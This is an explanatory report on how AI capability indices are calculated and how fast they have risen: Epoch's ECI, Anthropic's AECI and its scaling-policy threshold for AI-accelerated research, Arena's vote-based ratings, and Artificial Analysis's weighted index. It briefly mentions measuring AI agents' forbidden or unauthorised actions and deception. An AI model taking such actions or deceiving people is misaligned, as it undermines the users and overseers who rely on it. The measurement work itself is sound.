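On the ECI's S-shaped curve, a 14-point rise multiplies the odds of success by e^(14 × slope). For the two benchmarks in Epoch AI's example, the multiplier is about 3 for WeirdML (slope 0.08) and about 19 for ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). The table applies these multipliers to a given starting score.

| Score at the start | After 14 points, slope 0.08 | After 14 points, slope 0.21 |
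|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 99.4% |

At the current pace, a model that scores 50 percent on both benchmarks would score 75 percent on the first and 95 percent on the second a year later. A model that starts at 90 percent on the second would go from failing one task in ten to failing about one in 170. At 6 points a year, the odds of success would grow only 1.6-fold on the first benchmark and 3.5-fold on the second, raising a score of 50 percent to 62 or 78 percent. The difference between the two rates is therefore easier to see on the second benchmark, which is steeper.

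Actual scores do not follow the table's slopes exactly. In early data that Epoch AI published to help readers interpret the index, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of 138.8 and solved 8 percent of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini at medium effort had an ECI of 142.0 and solved 19 percent. The odds of solving a problem rose 2.7-fold over about 3 points, an increase in ECI that the frontier now makes in less than three months. This is steeper than either slope in the table, though a single pair of models is weak evidence of a benchmark's true slope.

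Epoch AI also relates ECI points to METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year, doubling about every four months. At 6 points a year, it would double every ten months. This relationship is based on data up to the launch, and nothing in the ECI's formula guarantees that it still holds.

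### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own index by the same method and has reported it since releasing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A day after publishing that model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the index's name to AECI so that readers would not confuse the "internal fork" with Epoch AI's public index. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal.

The purpose is different from Epoch AI's. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that tie its safety measures to what its models can do, Anthropic has to watch for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. A feedback loop of that kind should eventually bend the capability trend upwards. Anthropic therefore picks an earlier model as a breakpoint and fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio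 of 1 means no change of pace. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page in the online notes of the data scientist Hugo Bowne-Anderson, lists the results for Claude Mythos Preview with three different breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

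The slope before the breakpoint barely depends on where the break is placed, but the slope after it more than doubles when the break moves to Claude Opus 4.6. That model came out on 5 February 2026, two months before the Mythos Preview card, so the slope of 67.4 points a year mostly reflects one jump of about 11 points between two neighbouring models. The other two breakpoints spread the jump over four and six months, which makes their slopes more believable, although a single outstanding model can still produce much of the apparent acceleration.

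Claude Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. According to Bowne-Anderson's notes, a different but equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could have given its strengths more or less weight. Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upwards but attributed this to advances by its human researchers rather than to AI speeding up the work.

The public ECI offers a partial check. Anthropic's models rose there by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5, which is a ratio of 1.7. Over much the same time the overall frontier kept to 15 points a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5 when it appeared, whereas Claude Fable 5 took first place, so some of Anthropic's faster pace was the company catching up with its competitors. A rise in one laboratory's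 slope is weaker evidence of a feedback loop if the frontier as a whole is no steeper. (Claude Mythos Preview is not in Epoch AI's September data, so the public frontier leaves out the very model that produced the bend.)

By November only one model was above the trend, so nobody could tell whether capability had jumped once and would keep rising at the old rate, or whether the slope had changed and the lead over the old trend would keep growing. Anthropic at first reported a jump. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the company later wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that a "change of slope" now fitted the AECI scores better.

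The same card gave an estimate of 1.88, with a 95 percent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which thezvi reads as Anthropic's figure for the acceleration of AI progress. The policy's threshold is a factor of 2, and Anthropic concluded that its use of the model did not speed up its research and development that much. Thezvi objects that Anthropic had no basis for confidence, because 32 of 100 refits came out at 2 or higher. Days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9-fold, and possibly up to threefold, although that estimate was for a more recent internal model. Thezvi argues from this evidence that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached.

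The objection to Anthropic's confidence is sound, since an interval that extends to 2.28 cannot exclude 2. But the refits don't show that the model crossed the threshold either, because about two thirds of them came out below it. The slope is also hard to use for this purpose because it measures the pace of results, whatever caused them. More computing power or better ideas from staff would raise it too, and a new model's effect on research would appear only in the scores of later models.

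The policy also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. The day after the release, thezvi reports, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic stated in it that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

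## How Arena turns votes into ratings and how fast the top rating has risen

The top rating on Arena's text leaderboard rose from 1,451 in October 2025 to 1,527 in November 2026, about 70 points a year. A 76-point lead means the newer model should win about 61 percent of votes against the older one. Ratings can also change when different people vote, when voters ask different things, or when Arena changes how it processes the votes.

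### From a vote to a rating

An Arena user can pick one of two anonymous answers, call a tie, or mark both as bad. Arena discards some votes before calculating ratings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), fewer than 4 percent of votes come from conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, and Arena removes these. It removes about 10 percent more because their prompts come up too often. Since September 2025 it has also excluded users who seem to vote arbitrarily.

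The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons. Arena says it chose this model partly because it is easy to extend with extra factors. Each AI model gets a rating R, and the probability that A beats B is:

```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, and 10^−0.25 is 0.56. A should therefore win 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64 percent, of decisive votes.

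| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected share of decisive votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but an opponent takes the place of the benchmark. A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. As on the ECI, a third model can link two that were never compared directly. If A wins 64 percent of its votes against B, and B wins 64 percent against C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76 percent of votes against it. This assumes that the gaps between models add up, which they may not if A is mainly good at code and C at poetry.

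A higher rating means a model should win more often against the same opponents, and the size of the gain depends on the opponent's rating. An extra 100 points raises the expected share of wins from 50 to 64 percent against an equal, but only from 91 to 95 percent against a model that was already 400 points behind.

Arena's predictions depend only on the difference between two models' ratings, so a model at 1,500 is not 50 percent better than a model at 1,000. Arena could subtract 900 from every rating without changing any prediction, and the same two models would then be at 600 and 100.

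### What happens to ties

The formula has no outcome for a tie, yet more than a third of the votes in Arena's data up to 2025 were ties. Arena's public code has counted a tie as half a win for each model, so the table's 64 percent for a 100-point lead is A's wins plus half of the ties. If a third of all votes are ties, A wins 47 percent of all votes and loses 19 percent, so it wins 71 percent of the decisive votes. The usual reading of a 100-point lead, that A wins 64 percent of decisive votes, is therefore exact only when there are no ties.

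This also means that rating gaps can widen if ties become rarer. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats with a single model. It leaves out battles where the user skips the vote, so none of these votes are ties. In the example above, dropping every tie would widen the gap between the two models from 100 points to about 155. The real effect was probably much smaller, because Arena added these votes to a large existing stock and expected scores to shift only slightly.

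### Why Arena stopped using Elo

People often call Arena's scores "Elo ratings", after the system used in chess. The site did use Elo at first. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that an Elo ranking depends on a setting for how strongly each win or loss moves the scores. In Elo, a model's rating changes after each match:

```
new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)
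```

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one vote can move a rating. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,500, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A rises to 1,516 and B falls to 1,484. B's win then moves the ratings slightly more, because B had the lower rating, and B finishes about 3 points ahead. If B had won first, A would have finished ahead. Bradley–Terry uses both votes at once and rates the models as equal.

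More votes don't cure this problem. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated match by match never settles on the true value, even if there is one, while a score fitted to all the votes together does. Elo suits chess players, who improve or decline over the years. A fixed version of an AI model shouldn't change, so it makes sense to weight its old and new votes equally. But votes from 2023 then still count, even if people would judge the same answers differently today.

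### The anchor and the error bars

Arena, like Epoch AI, has to choose where its scale sits. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published under the site's earlier name, sets Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from December 2023, at 1,114 and calculates every other score relative to it. Arena needs only one anchor, while the ECI needs two, because the 400 in Arena's formula sets the unit.

The anchor fixes Mixtral's score, but the other scores can still shift when users' tastes change. If users come to dislike the style of Mixtral's answers, it becomes weaker relative to the other models, but because its score can't fall, all the other scores rise instead. This would look like progress even if no model had improved.

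Arena also publishes an interval around each score. Until July 2025, it calculated these intervals by resampling the votes many times. It then switched to a formula that gave nearly the same results. At the same time, it improved its weighting of battles so that models with many votes don't dominate the fit. The new weighting made the intervals wider.

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* (2026), a third-party copy of Arena's data, shows how the intervals shrink as votes accumulate. In late October 2026, the 95 percent interval was ±9.4 points for Gemini 4 Carbon with 4,403 votes, ±6.6 for Gemini 4 Argon with 10,083, and ±4.2 for Claude Fable 5 with 44,253. These margins account for chance variation in the votes, but not for changes in who votes or what they ask.

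Arena uses the intervals to give each model a rank spread, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of other models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit exceeds its lower limit. On 22 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was first with an interval from 1,510.6 to 1,523.8. The upper limits for Claude Opus 5.5 (1,515.5) and Muse Wonder (1,516.8) were higher than 1,510.6, so Gemini 4 Argon's rank spread ran from first to third.

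### When the voters and prompts change

Arena's questions change every day, whereas a benchmark has the same questions for every model. LMArena studied votes from April to July 2025 and found that hard prompts made up 37 percent of requests and coding 26 percent, both substantially higher than before. Slightly more than half of the requests were in English, and the rest were in more than a hundred other languages.

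Some of the rise in hard prompts may come from the labelling. LMArena had switched to a different AI model for categorizing prompts, and in LMArena's own test the new model identified 60 percent of the hard prompts, up from 49 percent with the old one. The switch alone would raise the measured share of hard prompts by about a fifth, after accounting for prompts wrongly labelled hard.

Changes to the website can also move ratings, even when no model has changed. A new version, launched in May 2025, let people continue a conversation after voting, and the next two models received the winning answer as part of that conversation. About 30 percent of votes in the new data came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds if the earlier answers had also come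 from a Gemini model.

Arena found similar problems in the battles it inserts into ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier answers came from the same company. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

Individual scores still drift after such corrections. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had 1,500 points on Arena's board in September 2026, 1,491 on 22 October and 1,493 on 22 November. Claude Fable 5, which had over four times as many votes in October, stayed between 1,503 and 1,506. A change of less than ten points in a newly added model's score therefore means little.

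### The top rating from 2023 to 2026

In an article about its complete score history, Arena writes that the average score of the top five text models has risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500. Over a little less than three years, that would be roughly 170 points a year. This figure overstates progress. Arena changed from Elo to Bradley–Terry during that time and later began correcting for style by default. The first board also compared only small open models, so part of the early rise came from adding GPT-4, which already existed.

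The scores below come from Arena and copies of its tables. Hugging Face hosts a copy from spring 2025, and Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) reproduces the table for 25 June. The October 2025 score is from LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, and the latest is from the board Arena (2026) published on 22 November.

| Date | Leading text model | Rating | Corrected for style | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
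| Spring 2025 | Grok 3 preview | 1,404 | No | Hugging Face |
| 25 June 2025 | A Google model | 1,477 | No | Cherry Studio |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | Yes | LMArena |
| April 2026 | Probably Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | Probably | LLM Reference |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,506 | Yes | Arena |
| 22 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,517 | Yes | LLM Reference |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,528 | Yes | LLM Reference |
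| 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | Yes | Arena |

Arena changed how it calculates ratings during 2025, so the fall in the top rating from 1,477 to 1,451 that year does not mean that the best model got worse. The June table gave the style-corrected result only as a separate rank, but by late August Arena was using style-corrected scores by default on most of its boards. It had also changed the weighting of battles in July. Because of these changes, a growth rate cannot be calculated from the two ratings.

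The two scores before it are on the same kind of scale, but a rise of 73 points in a few months reflects one strong release more than a yearly pace. Some of the rise was also drift in the ratings, since xAI's best model, presumably still Grok 3, had 1,422 points in the June table, 18 more than in spring.

After the break, the top rating rose by 66 points in the year to 22 October 2026, or by about 76 if the year ends six days later. Measured up to 22 November, the rate is about 70 points a year. The rise was very uneven: the top rating gained 52 points between October 2025 and April 2026, only 3 in the next five months, and then 21 when the Gemini 4 models arrived. The April score is the least reliable in the series, because LLM Reference does not record how it was obtained. But MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's list of Arena's top five each July, supports the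 finding that the top rating rose slowly over the summer. In July 2026, two versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, still held second and fourth place.

### A longer comparison on one board

Comparing old and new models on the same board gives a better estimate of the growth rate since 2023 than joining boards from different years. The board of 22 November 2026 ranks 427 models, including some that led in earlier years. It gives scores for only some of them, but the ranks put bounds on the missing scores.

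According to MUFG, GPT-4 led in July 2023. Its original version from March 2023 now ranks 307th, below Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, and above a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had 1,280 points on Arena's September board. GPT-4's rating is therefore roughly 1,280 to 1,305 on the current scale. Gemini 4 Carbon is 222 to 247 points ahead after about 3.6 years, a rise of 61 to 68 points a year.

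The same method puts GPT-4o, which MUFG lists as the leader in July 2024, between 1,342 and 1,382. That implies the top rating has risen by 59 to 75 points a year since GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The estimate for the 14 months before that is 32 to 87 points a year, which is too wide a range to show whether progress has sped up.

The long-run estimate is close to the pace of the past year, and changes in Arena's method do not affect it because Arena calculated all of the ratings together. It still depends on old votes, since GPT-4 received most of its votes against models of its time, on the requests people made then. A chain of intermediate models connects GPT-4 to Gemini 4 Carbon, and an error in that chain would shift the estimate.

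A lead of 222 to 247 points means that people should prefer Gemini 4 Carbon to the original GPT-4 in about four votes out of five. Many requests are easy enough for an old model to answer well, which limits the margin even after more than three years of progress.

### A score of 1,231 in September 2026

A trade site gave 1,231 as the rating of the leading text model in September 2026. Compared with the scores above, this would mean that the top rating had fallen by about 270 points. Arena may have shifted its scale, or the number may not have come from Arena.

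Claude Fable 5 led Arena's own September board with 1,506 points. Arena's changelog, which covers the text board from July 2025 to 26 October 2026, records new filters, new weights and new kinds of votes, but no new anchor. The scale did not move unannounced either, since Granite 4.1 8B had 1,306 points in September and 1,305 in November. On this scale, a text model with 1,231 points would rank below 319th place, behind the January 2025 version of Mistral Small.

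So the 1,231 does not belong in the series. It may be a mistake, or it may have come from one of Arena's other boards, which rate models separately on tasks such as web development, search and images. Copies of Arena's data can mislead in other ways. For example, LLM Reference shows a "snapshot trend" of −87.71 points between 26 October and 20 November 2026, based on six models, although the top rating did not fall in that period.

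### How style affects the votes

In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced Arena's correction for style, which is based on the length of an answer and its number of headings, bold passages and list items. The correction adds these features to the Bradley–Terry formula. In simplified form:

```
log10(odds that A wins) = (R_A − R_B) / 400 + b × (style of A − style of B)
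```

Arena estimates b, the effect of style, and the ratings together from the votes. For example, suppose two models give equally good answers, but one writes more and wins 57 percent of the votes. Without the correction, that model would be rated 50 points higher. If longer answers also win 57 percent of the time among other models, Arena attributes the advantage to length and gives both models the same rating.

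Arena reports that the correction moved two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. Half a year later, Grok 3 was first on the uncorrected board but third after the correction.

Uncorrected ratings would rise if developers gradually taught their models to write longer answers, even if the content stayed the same, which is a good reason to measure growth with the corrected ratings. LMArena found that the estimated effects of style stayed fairly stable over time, so the correction has probably not added much to the trend.

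However, the correction can remove too much. A longer answer is sometimes better because it includes useful detail, which the formula doesn't distinguish from padding. The correction can also remove too little, because flattery and a friendly tone are not among the four features. Arena left it off its search board in August 2025 after noticing that the effects of style were different there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard, also based on votes, that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

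### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Developers can also improve their ratings by choosing which version of a model to enter. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its new model Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the version it released. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the board and updated its rules.

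Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as later saying that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top. The released version ranks 260th on the November 2026 board, behind the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Three weeks after Arena's statement, researchers from Cohere Labs, AI2, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper on unequal treatment of developers on Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. Cohere, which owns Cohere Labs, had models on the leaderboard and so had an interest in the outcome.

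The researchers analysed about two million battles between 243 models and looked for unreleased models answering under code names. They found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google's models had received 19.2 percent of all the data from the site and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent.

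Access to this data can help a developer train for Arena. In the paper's experiment, the researchers trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on Arena-like prompts. The model won 23.5 percent of comparisons with a fixed opponent when trained with no Arena data, and 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mix. Because the test prompts resembled the training data, the experiment shows that a developer can train for Arena's mix of requests, but it doesn't show that the model became better in general.

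Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the version that a company releases, so a company can't simply report its best private result. It also objected that the paper's simulation of private testing treated real differences between models as luck.

Gemini 4 Carbon's interval after 4,403 votes implies a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that many votes each, the best result would be about two standard deviations, or 10 points, too high by luck. Fresh votes after the release would remove this advantage. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models it had tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in.

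But if the 27 versions really differ in how much people like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best one would be about 40 points above the average and would keep its lead in fresh votes. Arena is right that this wouldn't be a statistical error. It would still be a problem for anyone who reads the rating as a measure of general capability, because the company would have selected the version voters like most, which may not be the one that does the best work.

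Private testing affects the growth rate only if it becomes more common or more effective. It was already widespread when the paper came out. Arena (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models by April 2025. Companies with no access to private testing, or less experience with it, would have had more to gain in the following years, but there is no good estimate of how much private testing has added to the top rating.

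### Can voters still tell the best models apart?

On the November 2026 board, the first and fifteenth models are 34 points apart, so the leader should win 55 percent of votes between them. The new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, appeared more than eight months after Claude Opus 4.6 and should win 53 percent of votes against it. Some newer models score no better than the ones they replaced. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record by a wide margin, but its Arena score is 1,502, two points below Claude Fable 5.

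One explanation is that many requests are now too easy for a better model to give a noticeably better answer. Suppose a new model wins 64 percent of votes on difficult requests, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points, and half the votes on easy ones, where the answers are equally good. If half of the requests are easy, the new model wins 57 percent of votes overall and its lead falls to 49 points. If 80 percent are easy, its lead is only 20 points. As the share of easy requests grew, Arena's top rating could rise more and more slowly even if the best models kept improving at the same pace on difficult work.

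Arena has tried to deal with this by picking out more demanding prompts. Its Hard category contains about a third of all prompts, whereas Arena Expert, introduced in November 2025, contains only the 5.5 percent that call for the deepest and most specific reasoning. Arena says that this separates the models more sharply. But with only 5.5 percent of the votes, an interval becomes about four times as wide, so a margin of 4 points would grow to about 18. Unless the gaps between models grow by at least the same factor, the expert board will rank the leaders less reliably than the general one.

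The board for software and IT prompts has more data, with about 3.1 million of the 9.2 million text votes. Arena (2026) gives Gemini 4 Carbon 1,549 points there, 22 more than on the general board. If both boards use the same anchor, the model has a larger lead over old models in software than in general use, which fits the idea that easy requests hide some of the progress. However, the software board separates the top two models by only 1 point, compared with 7 on the general board.

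Voters may also want something other than what developers have been improving. Scale AI found that people did not consistently prefer reasoning models in everyday chat. On Arena's November leaderboard, the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o ranks 101st, ahead of GPT-5.2 (108th) and GPT-5 (113th), both at the high reasoning setting. Harder prompts won't fully solve this if users like the older model's manner or can't check whether the answer to a hard question is right.

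The Gemini 4 models raised the top rating by 21 points in about two months, so the rating has not completely saturated. The rise seems too large to be chance, though its exact size is uncertain. But Arena no longer relies on preference votes alone. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a ranking for factual accuracy, added in July 2026, and an index of unauthorised actions and deception by AI agents, added in October. The agent leaderboard, which opened in June, uses signs of success or failure during longer tasks, such as whether the user had to correct the model or downloaded the finished file.

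## How commercial indices are calculated and what growth they show

During 2026, the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose at a rate of 7 to 42 points per year, depending on the version of the index. Each of these versions lasted less than six months. Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests and changing their weights, so a gain has a clear meaning only within one version.

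### What goes into version 5.0.1

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5.0.1 in November 2026. It runs the nine evaluations itself, under the same conditions for every model.

| Evaluation | Category | Weight | Tasks | Attempts at each | What enters the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 15% | 91 | 1 | A rating from comparisons, rescaled |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | 657 | 1 | Share of objectives met, or zero after a forbidden action |
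| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | 100 | 5 | Share of answers that meet every criterion |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | 132 | 3 | Points for quality, or zero if an essential check fails |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | 66 | 3 | Share of attempts that pass every check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Science | 15% | 70 | 3 | Share of attempts that pass every check |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | 10% | 40 | 5 | Share of correct answers |
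| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 10% and 5% | 3,000 | 1 | Accuracy, and one minus the hallucination rate |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | 1,000 | 1 | Share of correct answers |

In AA-Briefcase, a model works through simulated office projects with thousands of source files. AutomationBench-AA tests routine work across business apps, and GDP.pdf consists of questions about long professional documents. FrontierCode tests whether a model can make changes to real open-source software that its maintainers would accept. CritPt consists of research-level physics problems, and HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Five of the nine evaluations, which together carry 60 percent of the weight, require the model to work through many steps with tools.

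Each task counts for more in a benchmark with fewer tasks. A physics problem solved on all five attempts adds 0.25 points to the index, as much as 25 correct answers on HLE-Diamond or 75 on AA-Omniscience. If we treat the tasks as a sample of all those the company might have chosen, a model's index score has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, even excluding AA-Briefcase. Two models tested on the same tasks may be easier to tell apart than this error suggests, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one is better in general.

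### From a rating to index points

AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's, but with AI judges instead of human voters. The judges compare two models' work on quality of analysis and on presentation. The company also converts the models' pass rates on a checklist into artificial head-to-head matches. It combines the analysis, presentation and checklist results into one rating, with GPT-5.5's rating at medium effort set to 1,000.

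Unlike the other results, a rating isn't a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it before averaging:

```
converted score = (rating − 500) / 2000, held between 0 and 1
```

GPT-5.5 at medium effort scores 0.25, which contributes 3.75 of the 15 available points. A model rated 100 points higher scores 0.30 and contributes 4.5 points, so 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. Rating gains above 2,500 add nothing.

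Artificial Analysis chose the numbers 500 and 2,000, which affect the growth rate. If it divided by 1,000 instead of 2,000, the same improvement in office work would add twice as much to the index until models reached the upper limit. The company says it may change these numbers as models improve.

It also freezes each model's converted rating when the model joins the index, which keeps old index scores from drifting every time a new model joins, as they can on the ECI. Raschka points out that the published rating can later change while the official total stays the same. If later comparisons show that a rating was 100 points too high, for example, the extra 0.75 points remain in the index.

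### Percentages that mean different things

The other results are percentages, but they don't all respond to improvement in the same way. GDP.pdf has about 13 criteria per task, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A model that meets each criterion 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 25 percent of tasks. At 95 percent per criterion, it would pass about 51 percent. That gain would add 1.3 points to the index, whereas scoring by the average share of criteria met would add 0.25.

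AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit, but a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule, for example by changing something it was supposed to leave alone. A model can therefore raise its score a lot by breaking fewer rules, without learning to do any new kind of work.

AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it attempts to answer instead of declining. A model that declined all 3,000 questions would have an accuracy of zero and a hallucination rate of zero, so it would earn the full 5 points for the hallucination rate.

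Real models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2 percent, up from 65.4 for Claude Fable 5, but a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent, up from 63.6. With the weights in use at the time, 8 percent for accuracy and 4 percent for avoiding hallucinations, the higher accuracy added 0.14 index points and the higher hallucination rate removed 0.36. The newer model answered more questions correctly but also guessed more often, so its results on this test lowered its total by about 0.22 points.

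The index mainly tests text, but HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images. Models that can't process images receive only the text of these questions and are still graded on them, so up to 2.7 index points are largely out of reach for these models.

### AI models as graders

OpenAI models judge answers in four tests that together carry 45 percent of the weight. GPT-5.6 Luna grades GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, and GPT-6 Luna grades FrontierCode alongside automatic tests. When a question has an answer key, the judge mostly has to recognise the right answer in different words, so there is little room for favouritism, though there is more when it judges a document or a piece of code.

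For AA-Briefcase, the company uses panels of judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. One judge decides each comparison, and the same judge always handles a given checklist item. This spreads the bias of individual judges, but it can't remove a preference all three share, such as for a certain style of report.

Changing graders has had little effect so far. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of three tests and updated a fourth. It found that most models' scores changed by less than one index point, although Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

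### What a weighted average rewards

A gain of ten percentage points on either HLE-Diamond or the hard subset of CritPt adds one point to the index. The company created the CritPt subset by starting with 70 physics problems and removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. Unlike the ECI, the index does not adjust for difficulty, so gains on the remaining problems get no extra weight for being harder to achieve.

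However, the choice of problems has much the same effect as a bonus. Suppose a model solves the 30 easy problems and 20 of the 40 hard ones, and its successor solves ten more of the hard ones. On all 70 problems, the score rises from 71 to 86 percent, which would add 1.4 index points at CritPt's weight. On the hard subset, the same improvement raises the score from 50 to 75 percent and adds 2.5 points.

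The company has also changed its weights. In January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, accuracy and avoiding hallucinations on AA-Omniscience each had a weight of 6.25 percent, but accuracy now counts twice as much. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved weight towards work with tools and gave 20 percent to its test of practical office tasks alone.

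The weights affect how fast the index grows when abilities improve at different speeds. If scores rose by 20 points a year in knowledge work and by 10 in the other three categories, the index would rise by 12.5 points a year with equal weights. It would rise by 13.4 if knowledge work had a weight of 34 percent, as the similar "agents" category did in June. The difference is small because the company spreads the weight fairly evenly.

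### Growth within each version

| Version | First reading | Last reading | Length | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, to the end of May | 50, early January 2026 | 61, 31 May | About 145 days | About 28 |
| 4.0, including Claude Fable 5 | 50, early January | 64.9, 9 June | About 154 days | About 35 |
| 4.1 | 60, 16 June | 61, 6 August | 51 days | 7 |
| 4.1.1 | 63, 6 August | 66, 1 September | 26 days | 42 |

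The longest stretch, version 4.0, starts with GPT-5.2, which scored 50 points according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* and 51 according to another news article, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis revised one test's ratings and replaced two graders while this version was in use, so the scale wasn't completely fixed.

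Claude Opus 4.8 scored the 61 points at the end of May. The figure comes from a third-party copy of the table, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), but other evidence supports it. Artificial Analysis's own announcement of Claude Fable 5 (2026) gives that model 64.9 points, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance* reports a 5.7 percent gain over its predecessor, which implies about 61.4 points for the earlier model.

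Including that one model, released nine days later, raises the yearly rate from 28 to 35 points. Moving the start date back to GPT-5.2's release in December 2025, before version 4.0 existed, lowers the rate to about 30.

The two shorter versions give much less reliable rates. On version 4.1, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 61, one point above Claude Fable 5. Because the scores are rounded to whole numbers, the true rise could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points, or 0 to 14 points a year. For version 4.1.1, the same rounding gives a range of 28 to 56 points a year. Claude Opus 5 also holds the starting score of 63 on that version, so the increase from 61 to 63 comes from the new version, not a better model.

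The slow summer rate also depends on which model it is measured from. When version 4.1 began, Artificial Analysis noted that the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, was temporarily unavailable. The best model customers could use was Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points. Measured from that score, the rise to 61 would be 36 points a year instead of 7. Over a short period, a frontier based on all released models can therefore differ a lot from one based on available models.

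Higher scores can also come from using more tokens per answer. Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting scored 4 points higher than Claude Fable 5 but used about 1.7 times as many output tokens. The extra tokens don't explain the whole improvement, though, because Artificial Analysis found that a lower setting of the new model matched or beat the old one on both score and token use.

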